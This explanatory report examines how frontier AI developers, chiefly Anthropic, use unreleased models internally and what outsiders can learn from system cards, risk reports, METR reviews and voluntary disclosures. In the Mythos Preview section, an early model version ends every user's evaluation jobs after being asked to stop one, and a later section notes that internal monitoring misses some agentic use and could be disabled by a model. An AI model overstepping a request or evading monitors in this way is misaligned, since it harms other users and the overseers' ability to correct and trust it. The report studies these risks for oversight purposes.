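# What outsiders can learn about how AI developers use their own models

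## Internal models and what outsiders want to know about them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. The public knows them by products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, but their staff usually work with newer models. An internal model is one that the developer's staff or systems use and that the public cannot use, or cannot use yet. Internal use is a wider term that covers whatever a developer does with its own models for its own work, such as coding, research, testing and security, whether or not the model is also on sale.

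Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for systems available exclusively to the organisation that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow, because a model that customers can buy may also be helping to build its successor. It defines internal deployment by the task instead, and includes any model whose work shapes the developer's research or infrastructure.

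### From training to release

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview calls them snapshots. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards.) Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version without any safeguards and uses it in some tests of dangerous capabilities, where refusals would interfere.

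A developer's staff start using a model before its training is finished. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff start as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. Training continues while staff use that version and report problems. The company adjusts the training in response, and a later version replaces the one in use. Outside testers and a few early customers get access at some point during this process. General release comes last, if it happens at all, with filters and usage limits that internal versions may lack.

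The time a model spends in internal use before release varies. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at weeks or months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary, puts it at months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers keep training new models in the meantime, so when one model reaches customers, its successor is often already usable inside the company.

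Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared to be more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model it had given to anyone outside the company. Staff used Model 2 heavily, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell. A year earlier, AI Frontiers had argued that a company whose model speeds up research has good reason to keep it from competitors. Danger is another reason to withhold a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that staff at the two companies thought some unreleased models were unfit for release. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether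 a model has been withheld because it was a routine experiment, to protect a commercial advantage or for fear of harm.

Training continues during internal use, so a model's name refers to several versions of it. Except where noted, Anthropic ran the evaluations in the Mythos Preview card on the final snapshot with its safeguards on. By then, staff had spent weeks using earlier snapshots, which caused nearly all the serious problems. Outsiders who read the test results therefore learn mostly about the version that staff received last.

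### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a model passing through these steps, and its dates show how long a model can be in use before the public learns about it.

Early signs in training suggested the model was very capable, and for the first time Anthropic limited the first usable version to a small testing group for 24 hours before opening it to staff in general. During that time, a team drawn from alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), interpretability (the study of what goes on inside them) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and watched what the model did. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the restriction. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

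The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, thirty days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. When asked about it, the company confirmed the model and said that a small group of early access customers was already testing it.

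Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and published the system card the same day. It did not put the model on general sale, mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 40 organisations received access, only for cybersecurity work. The "at least six weeks" cited by Maheshwari and colleagues is the 42 days from 24 February to 7 April. In June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Ordinary customers therefore got access to a model of this class more than three months after Anthropic's staff did.

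Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use before the announcement. In one, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every user's similar jobs despite specific warnings to be careful. The company wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first gave these versions to staff. The 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviour, which the company discovered only in later, monitored use. This was partly because the automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and rare behaviour shows up only over many such sessions. Anthropic therefore learned what its model would do largely by using it, and outsiders read about it afterwards.

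Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, has since announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

### Why internal use matters outside the company

Customers reach a model through a limited, metered and logged connection, while staff can give the same model far more access. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal system may have read access to the company's private code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems it can call on. Internal users can often change the model's standing instructions too, and the safeguards may be weaker.

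Internal models also do a different kind of work. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using Mythos Preview heavily within the company for coding, data generation and other agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions on its own. By August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Some of this work contributes to the next model. Charnock and colleagues note that a faulty or compromised model used in this way could distort safety research, introduce weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data. Kwon and Casper make the related point that how a company uses its best model internally affects which models everybody else gets later, and when.

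In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves can steal it as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and if it pursues goals nobody gave it, it can do so during training or internal use. If staff have already been using the model for two months, tests just before release do nothing about these dangers during that time.

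Kwon and Casper report that developers justify relaxing filters for internal use on the grounds that the users are known employees and the company controls the environment, whereas the filters exist to stop anonymous strangers from misusing a product. This reasoning has some force for misuse, but it is much weaker for the third of METR's dangers. For example, the person who asked Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job was a trusted researcher making an ordinary request.

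### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues sort what an outsider would need to know into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and propose concrete questions under each. They based the four categories on what developers already publish about released models and on risks identified in earlier research. The table pairs one question from each category with what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview.

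| Kind of information | One question | Anthropic on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in sensitive fields such as hacking? | A leap in finding and exploiting unknown software flaws |
| Usage | For which kinds of task does the developer use them? | Coding, data generation, other agentic work |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place during internal use? | Among others, automated monitoring that searches records of the model's work for bad behaviour |
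| Governance | Who has access? | A small testing group for 24 hours, then staff widely |

Some of these answers are more informative than others. "Widely" doesn't specify how many people use a model, so Charnock and colleagues ask roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. "Coding" can mean suggesting a line for an engineer to accept or working alone overnight, so they also ask whether models run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

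Each category of information is of little use without the others. A very capable model poses a different problem when ten people use it on a sealed test machine than when it has write access to the training code. A description of monitoring means little to someone who does not know how much of the model's work is monitored. So a good benchmark score, which is what developers publish most readily, can add very little to what an outsider knows about internal use.

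### Who is looking, and how good the evidence is

"Outsiders" here means at least three groups, and they do not see the same things.

The public, including journalists and independent researchers, learns about internal models from what companies choose to publish and what leaks out. When a model is released, users report faults, researchers test it and competitors point out its weaknesses. Kwon and Casper write that internal use generates no such signals, which is slightly too strong, since the March data leak and the employees behind Mills's report both provided signals that no company had planned. But such signals are irregular, and outsiders can't rely on getting more of them.

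Evaluators under contract see more, on terms agreed with the developer. The fullest example so far is the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought (the working text a model produces before it answers) and received non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI.

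Governments are the third group. They can test a model if the developer gives them access, as Anthropic did when it provided Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government bodies. They can also require reports by law. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But legal power does not guarantee the most detailed information. California receives summaries rather than the underlying test data, while METR, a private organization that cannot compel disclosure, read the models' raw reasoning. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know which internal systems exist in order to ask about them, but has no independent way to find out.

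Whoever is looking, a piece of information can come in one of three grades.

The lowest level of evidence is a company's assertion. Anthropic had to explain why Mythos Preview had improved more than the earlier trend predicted, and whether AI was already speeding up its own development. It replied that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Readers can only decide whether to believe it. Nobody else has confirmed the admission that the 24-hour check missed the worst behaviour either, but it embarrasses the company, so it deserves more belief than a favourable claim in the same document. It still gives no assurance that "a few dozen" is the full count.

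A company's claim is stronger evidence when someone else has checked it. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the source of the gains, but this kind of disclosure helps the public only once a reviewer has said openly what they saw and whether it supported the company's claim. Companies in METR's pilot could remove non-public information from the report, or withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. METR also acknowledged that wanting to keep good working relationships had affected some of its judgement calls. Its verdict is much stronger evidence than a company's word, but weaker than that of an assessor whose report companies could not edit and whose review they could not quit.

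The best evidence is the kind readers can examine for themselves, and there is very little of it on internal use. Anthropic's capability index comes close. It tracks the company's progress by combining many benchmark results into a single score, and anyone can reproduce the method from public data. But the figures in the card also draw on private benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Releasing a model also provides only limited evidence about internal use. Anyone can now test Claude Fable 5, but it has safeguards that its twin Mythos 5 lacks, and it runs without the access to code and training systems that staff can give a model inside the company.

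## What developers publish about their own use of AI

Most of what the public knows about internal use comes from documents that developers write themselves. A developer has logs of what its models did, records of code changes, scores on private tests and the opinions of its staff. It publishes a small selection of this in system cards, risk reports and blog posts about research and engineering. Staff surveys usually get only a line or two in one of these documents. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to private evidence, so Anthropic's publications are the best place to see what a developer leaves out.

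### System cards and risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model, so a model it never releases gets no card. If Anthropic published only system cards, there would be no public record of Model 2.

In the cards, Anthropic has repeatedly estimated how much AI speeds up its own research, and the estimates have changed quickly. In the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, it judged that the effect was well short of a lasting doubling in its pace of progress, and was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave about 1.7 times. Anthropic did not publish the method behind its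 April judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether these estimates all measure the same thing.

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model, and to discuss more than the properties of its models. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's position as of 15 July, including unreleased models. The report includes some of each of the four kinds of information that Charnock and colleagues ask for.

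Anthropic wrote that capabilities increased less from Mythos 5 to Model 2 than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It based this partly on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that people at Anthropic had already solved. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on CoBench, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. This is odd because Mythos 5 is more than two points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, according to figures in a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the problems for an explanation because they are internal to the company.

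The two accounts also disagree about what a score of 85% would mean. Mowshowitz says it is the level at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff, while 新智元 says it is the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers. Mowshowitz's reading is probably safer, because he worked through the report section by section. The difference matters because a model could match people at diagnosing old problems and still be unable to run a research programme.

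The report is vaguer about usage. Its description of the work that staff give Mythos 5 and Model 2 is almost the same as the one Anthropic wrote for Mythos Preview four months earlier. It offers even less evidence on other fields. The estimate that AI speeds up robotics research by 10% comes from one person Anthropic interviewed.

Anthropic was much more specific about safety mitigations. Mowshowitz quotes its description of the automated monitoring. One monitor scans the output of most internal users when a model reasons at length before answering. It covers all such traffic from the most common agent software and 5% of some other traffic. A second monitor scans both prompts and outputs in a 25% sample of cases where the model might take an action with real consequences. A further stage filters out false alarms, and researchers examine about 50 records a week by hand.

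Anthropic also published the monitoring's weaknesses. The filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. The monitoring misses some agentic use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and a model could disable it by simple means. A reader would need the weekly total of sessions to know how small a share the 50 hand-checked records are.

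Anthropic said it now holds a formal review before staff get a new model. The review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussion among the people responsible, and relies largely on tests of older checkpoints. For Model 2, Anthropic began with limited use in places with better controls. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, had the power to request an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

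### What comes out before printing

Anthropic removed some text from an earlier report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It said that some passages would have made misuse easier and that others would have revealed commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The company's technical staff and some outside reviewers could read the full text.

Readers of the public version cannot check whether such cuts are fair. METR could check the cuts to an earlier pilot report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, because Anthropic gave it the text before and after redaction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes those cuts as fairly small and justified. They concerned how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how one generation differed from another, and the state of its internal research. METR singled out the removed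 details of how much Anthropic had scaled up its models and how Opus 4 differed from 4.1 as important to its own conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note about what it had shared.

METR's review also led Anthropic to revise its report before publishing it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the issues in the meantime. The public therefore read a better argument than Anthropic's original, but saw only some of the criticism that led to the changes.

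*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the August report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, which is reassuring about censorship, but the reviewers could judge only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to put in the internal report.

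Information from other developers is more scattered. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss, which is evidence about capability but does not cover usage, safeguards or governance. On governance at xAI, Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that the company has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. METR's pilot in early 2026, which did not include xAI, showed that Google, Meta and OpenAI can put together an account of usage and safeguards when an outsider asks for one.

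### What the productivity figures measure

Anthropic and its staff have put several numbers on how much AI helps them, and the numbers describe different things.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 times | Staff's own productivity with Mythos Preview | Staff estimates |
| About 12 times | Staff's own speed with the most capable internal model, October 2026 | Informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service |
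| 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 | Code records |
| Less than 2 times | Pace of Anthropic's AI research, July 2026 | Internal indicators and judgement |

Only the last of these figures is about the speed of research. The figure for code looks the most solid because it comes from records rather than opinions. It rose from about 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. But a count of code is a poor measure of progress, as a few steps of arithmetic show.

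Suppose a researcher spends half their time on code and half on everything else, and both matter equally to the result. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists usually start from, the researcher's output is the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code with no change in the rest gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. Even that is an overestimate, because it treats each new line as equal in usefulness to an old one. AI often takes more lines to do the same job, and when code is easy to produce, people write things they would not have bothered with before.

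More output per researcher does not speed up progress by the same factor either, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.) To find better algorithms and model designs, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, taking another square root reduces the factor of 2.8 to about 1.7. A model's capability also depends on how much computing power goes into training it, which does not grow just because researchers work faster. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. At that ratio, algorithms that improve 1.7 times as fast would speed up overall progress by roughly a third to a half. Progress could therefore be well under twice as fast even with eight times as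 much code.

Similarly, even if the staff's fourfold estimate were exactly right, algorithms would improve only about twice as fast, which Cotra estimates is too little to double overall progress. That fits what Anthropic wrote in April. The twelvefold estimate is harder to dismiss because it is close to what Cotra calculates would be enough. In her model, doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold speed-up of researchers at first, and perhaps tenfold once they have used up the easier ideas. This agreement is weak support, though, because the model is very simple and the staff's figure is only an impression. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff answered with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

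People can misjudge how AI affects their speed. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

The trial used early-2025 models, and its result no longer holds for current ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says that newer models do seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld some tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. This removed the tasks with the largest gains, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the data showed. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

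The trial shows that people who feel faster can misjudge the change in their speed by about 40 percentage points, and can even be slower. That is reason enough not to treat a staff poll as a measurement, though the trial does not show that Anthropic's staff are wrong to feel faster.

Forecasters still want such figures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast from "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Anthropic's two staff estimates, the remainder would rise from 3 to 11 between April and October, which is nearly two doublings. Part of that rise could come from the switch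 from one kind of survey to another.

### The survey behind the February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, mainly on the basis of a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company could not rely on its own tests of how well the model worked unaided because the model had reached the top of most of them, so it surveyed 16 members of staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

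METR obtained the survey questions and a description of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

The main problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had privately put the chance that a model can replace a junior researcher at 49%, which is far from "very low".

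The count was also wrong. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five, not with the people whose answers had implied less risk. It then wrote that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that one of them never directly answered the question again, and that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. "None of the participants" therefore covered eleven people who chose the lowest answer at first, four who switched to it after a follow-up, and one who did not answer again. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

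The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Staff read at the top of the form that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher danger level "out or in". The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic report indicators that change earlier, such as its research spending and how efficient its algorithms are becoming.

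METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research. Research could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people just chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A purely internal model has no such record of public use. If Anthropic had based a similar conclusion about Model 2 on a similar survey, METR would have had much less other evidence to rely on.

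### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was also judging the overall pace of its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this, which Cotra summarises as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the work. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to another cause, such as more computing power.

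In the public report, Anthropic described a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

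Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could just as well have imagined 1.3, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2.

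Anthropic chose its wording partly because it believed that its central estimate was, if anything, too high. It also wrote that its models had not replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. And it treated the threshold as an early warning of a much larger danger, in which AI research becomes self-reinforcing and capability grows at least a thousandfold within a year. Coming close to the threshold therefore would not mean that the danger had arrived. Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most specific tests could no longer measure improvement and it was seeing early signs of acceleration.

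An indicator of 1.97 measures the rate of improvement, not all of which is necessarily due to AI. METR itself judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, which gives some support to a lower figure for AI's share. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and it covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Under those terms, a central estimate just under 2 is very close to the threshold.

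In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR reviewed the report alongside a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Readers can only partly assess the review's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the wider study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

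The review came out on 5 November, 83 days after the report and almost four months after the date the report describes. The same week, as Cotra notes, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

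## Why voluntary disclosures give a skewed picture

Companies choose most of what they publish about internal use, so readers have to judge what they left out as well as what they included. Economists have studied the same problem among sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their best-known result is an optimistic one, that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by withholding information. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed this independently.

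### Why silence should not pay

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, every value is equally likely, and a firm can prove its quality but can't fake it. If all firms keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 does better by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, buyers know the silent ones are between 0 and 0.5 and assume 0.25. Firms above 0.25 then disclose, buyers lower their estimate to 0.125, and so on until only the worst firm has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI developers, the public could find out who monitors internal models without laws or auditors, because everyone would correctly assume that silent developers don't monitor theirs.

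The argument holds only if disclosure is free, lying is impossible or too risky, and everyone agrees on which news is good. Buyers must also know that the firm has the information and notice when it stays silent. Before August 2026, nobody could think the worst of Anthropic for saying nothing about Model 2, because the public did not know that Model 2 existed.

### How firms get away with silence

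Dropping just one of these conditions can leave a large share of firms silent. In the early 1980s Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia each added a cost of disclosing. Call it c, and measure it on the same scale as quality. There will be some cut-off t below which firms stay silent. Silent firms are spread evenly between 0 and t, so buyers value each of them at t/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off gets t − c if it speaks and t/2 if it doesn't, and it is undecided when the two are equal:

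t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If the cost of disclosure, c, is 0.2, the quality cut-off is 0.4 and the 40% of firms below it disclose nothing. Buyers value a silent firm at 0.2, and a firm of quality 0.4 that discloses is also left with 0.2 after paying the cost. Many of the silent firms are middling rather than terrible. The firms that disclose have an average quality of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for all firms, so anyone who treats the published cases as typical will overestimate the quality of firms overall. If the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses.

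Ronald Dye (1985) kept disclosure free but supposed that some firms have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none. Take 100 firms, of which 75 know their quality. The 25 that don't know are silent and have an average quality of 0.5. Of the 75 that do know, those below the cut-off t also keep quiet. There are 75t of them, with an average of t/2. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent firm at the average of both. A firm at the cut-off is undecided when that average equals its own quality:

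(25 × 0.5 + 75t × t/2) ÷ (25 + 75t) = t.

Multiplying out and simplifying gives 3t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is t = 1/3. A third of the 75 informed firms, or 25, therefore keep quiet. Another 25 firms have nothing to disclose, so 50 of the 100 firms are silent, and half of those are withholding what they know.

The result changes a great deal if more firms are known to have the information. If 96 of the 100 firms have it, the same steps give a cut-off of 1/6. Only 20 firms are silent, but 16 of them are hiding what they know. A buyer should therefore be much more suspicious when a firm is silent about something that nearly every firm measures.

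Dye's case closely resembles internal use, because outsiders often don't know whether a developer has measured what they want to know. A developer that publishes no figure for how often its monitors miss bad behaviour may have a bad figure or none at all. Similarly, companies could leave METR's pilot silently, so the public could not have told a company that left from one that never took part.

### Good news for investors, bad news for regulators

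AI developers' audiences disagree about what counts as good news, unlike used-car buyers, who all want a car that works. A very strong internal model is good news to investors, who expect a valuable product, but bad news to a regulator who worries about what the model could do before anyone outside the company has tested it.

Suppose a developer gains with investors and loses with regulators when both raise their estimate of its best model. A public statement reaches both groups, so the direction of the bias depends on which group matters more to the developer. If investors matter more, developers with strong models disclose and those with weak ones stay quiet, as in the examples above. If regulators matter more, the pattern reverses and the strongest models stay hidden. If the gain and loss are equal, proving a model's strength brings no net benefit, and even a slight drawback to disclosing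 is enough to keep the developer quiet.

A developer can have reasons to be vague about how it uses its own models even when it has no trade secret to protect. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its rivals might feel they had to speed up their own research. They also note that a developer could attract public or regulatory scrutiny by disclosing that its models work with little human oversight.

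Some kinds of news please or displease everyone, which makes the likely bias easier to predict.

| News about an internal model | Investors and customers | Regulators | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is very capable | Good | Worrying | Prominent in research announcements, cautious wording in safety documents |
| It often fails at hard tasks | Bad | Reassuring | Prominent in safety documents, little or nothing in research announcements |
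| A safeguard works well | Good | Good | Published |
| It caused serious trouble in internal use | Bad | Bad | Withheld unless outsiders would find out anyway |

Companies sometimes depart from these tendencies. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed incidents that early versions of Mythos Preview had caused, perhaps because admitting faults makes a company's other claims easier to trust. A developer can also please both audiences with one announcement. When Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, citing its hacking skills, customers could conclude that the model was strong and regulators that the company was careful. The stated reason may have been entirely sincere, but Anthropic also had little to lose by publishing it.

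The first two rows fit the documents fairly well. Anthropic's statement in a risk report, "not yet by a factor of 2", made its progress sound slower than its private estimate did. Announcements about mathematics, by contrast, tend to make progress sound faster.

### What mathematics announcements reveal

Developers have repeatedly used unreleased models to work on open problems in mathematics and published the successes. These announcements are some of the most detailed public evidence of what internal models can do.

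Few people are as eager to announce a failed attempt as a successful one. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet written a paper but released millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. According to *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), he called the timing "horrible" but could not bear to wait any longer.

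Anthropic had published a failure at the same problem three months earlier. It wrote in August that an employee had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude had not succeeded. But Anthropic mentioned this failure to introduce a success. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie in the positions required for the hypothesis to be true. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Failing at a problem that has defeated everyone since 1859 also doesn't damage a company's reputation.

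Developers more often leave out the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published around the start of August, announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, which the company called its "next major model" and has since released. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. The announcement would have been the same whether the model had solved all ten of the problems it was given or ten out of 500.

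The figure of 500 comes from a rumour, and nobody should rely on it. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, passed on talk from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems", which would mean a success rate of about 2%. But the rumour illustrates how much failed attempts could add to the cost OpenAI gave, which was roughly $2,000 for the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed to find the solutions. Willison took this to be the cost of each solution, while OpenAI's wording reads more like a total for all ten. Either way, it leaves out the failures. If there were 490 of them and each cost as much as a success, the true cost per solution would be 50 times higher.

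Unreported attempts do not make a proof less correct. A proof that a computer can check is the strongest kind of evidence, and it shows that the model can sometimes do work of this difficulty. But to predict how the model will do on the next problem, an outsider also needs to know the success rate, the cost and the amount of human help, and has only the company's word for those.

A developer can fix the number of attempts by letting someone else choose the problems. OpenAI entered an internal model in First Proof, a challenge with problems set by outside mathematicians. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, an automated news summary, the model attempted ten proofs. Experts thought at least five were probably correct, and OpenAI changed its mind about another that it had first thought correct. These mixed results are less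 exciting than an announcement of ten advances, but they give a better idea of how reliable the model was on problems its developer had not picked.

### 372 out of about 4,000

OpenAI's next large release was more open about failure. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had surveyed mathematicians after OpenAI said that it had many new results but gave no details. More than 600 people replied. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, AGMAI asked developers to name the model, publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning, and give the time and cost for each result. It also asked developers who release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and how many similar problems their models failed to solve. AGMAI said it would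 prefer developers to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether, and urged them not to use mathematical results as marketing.

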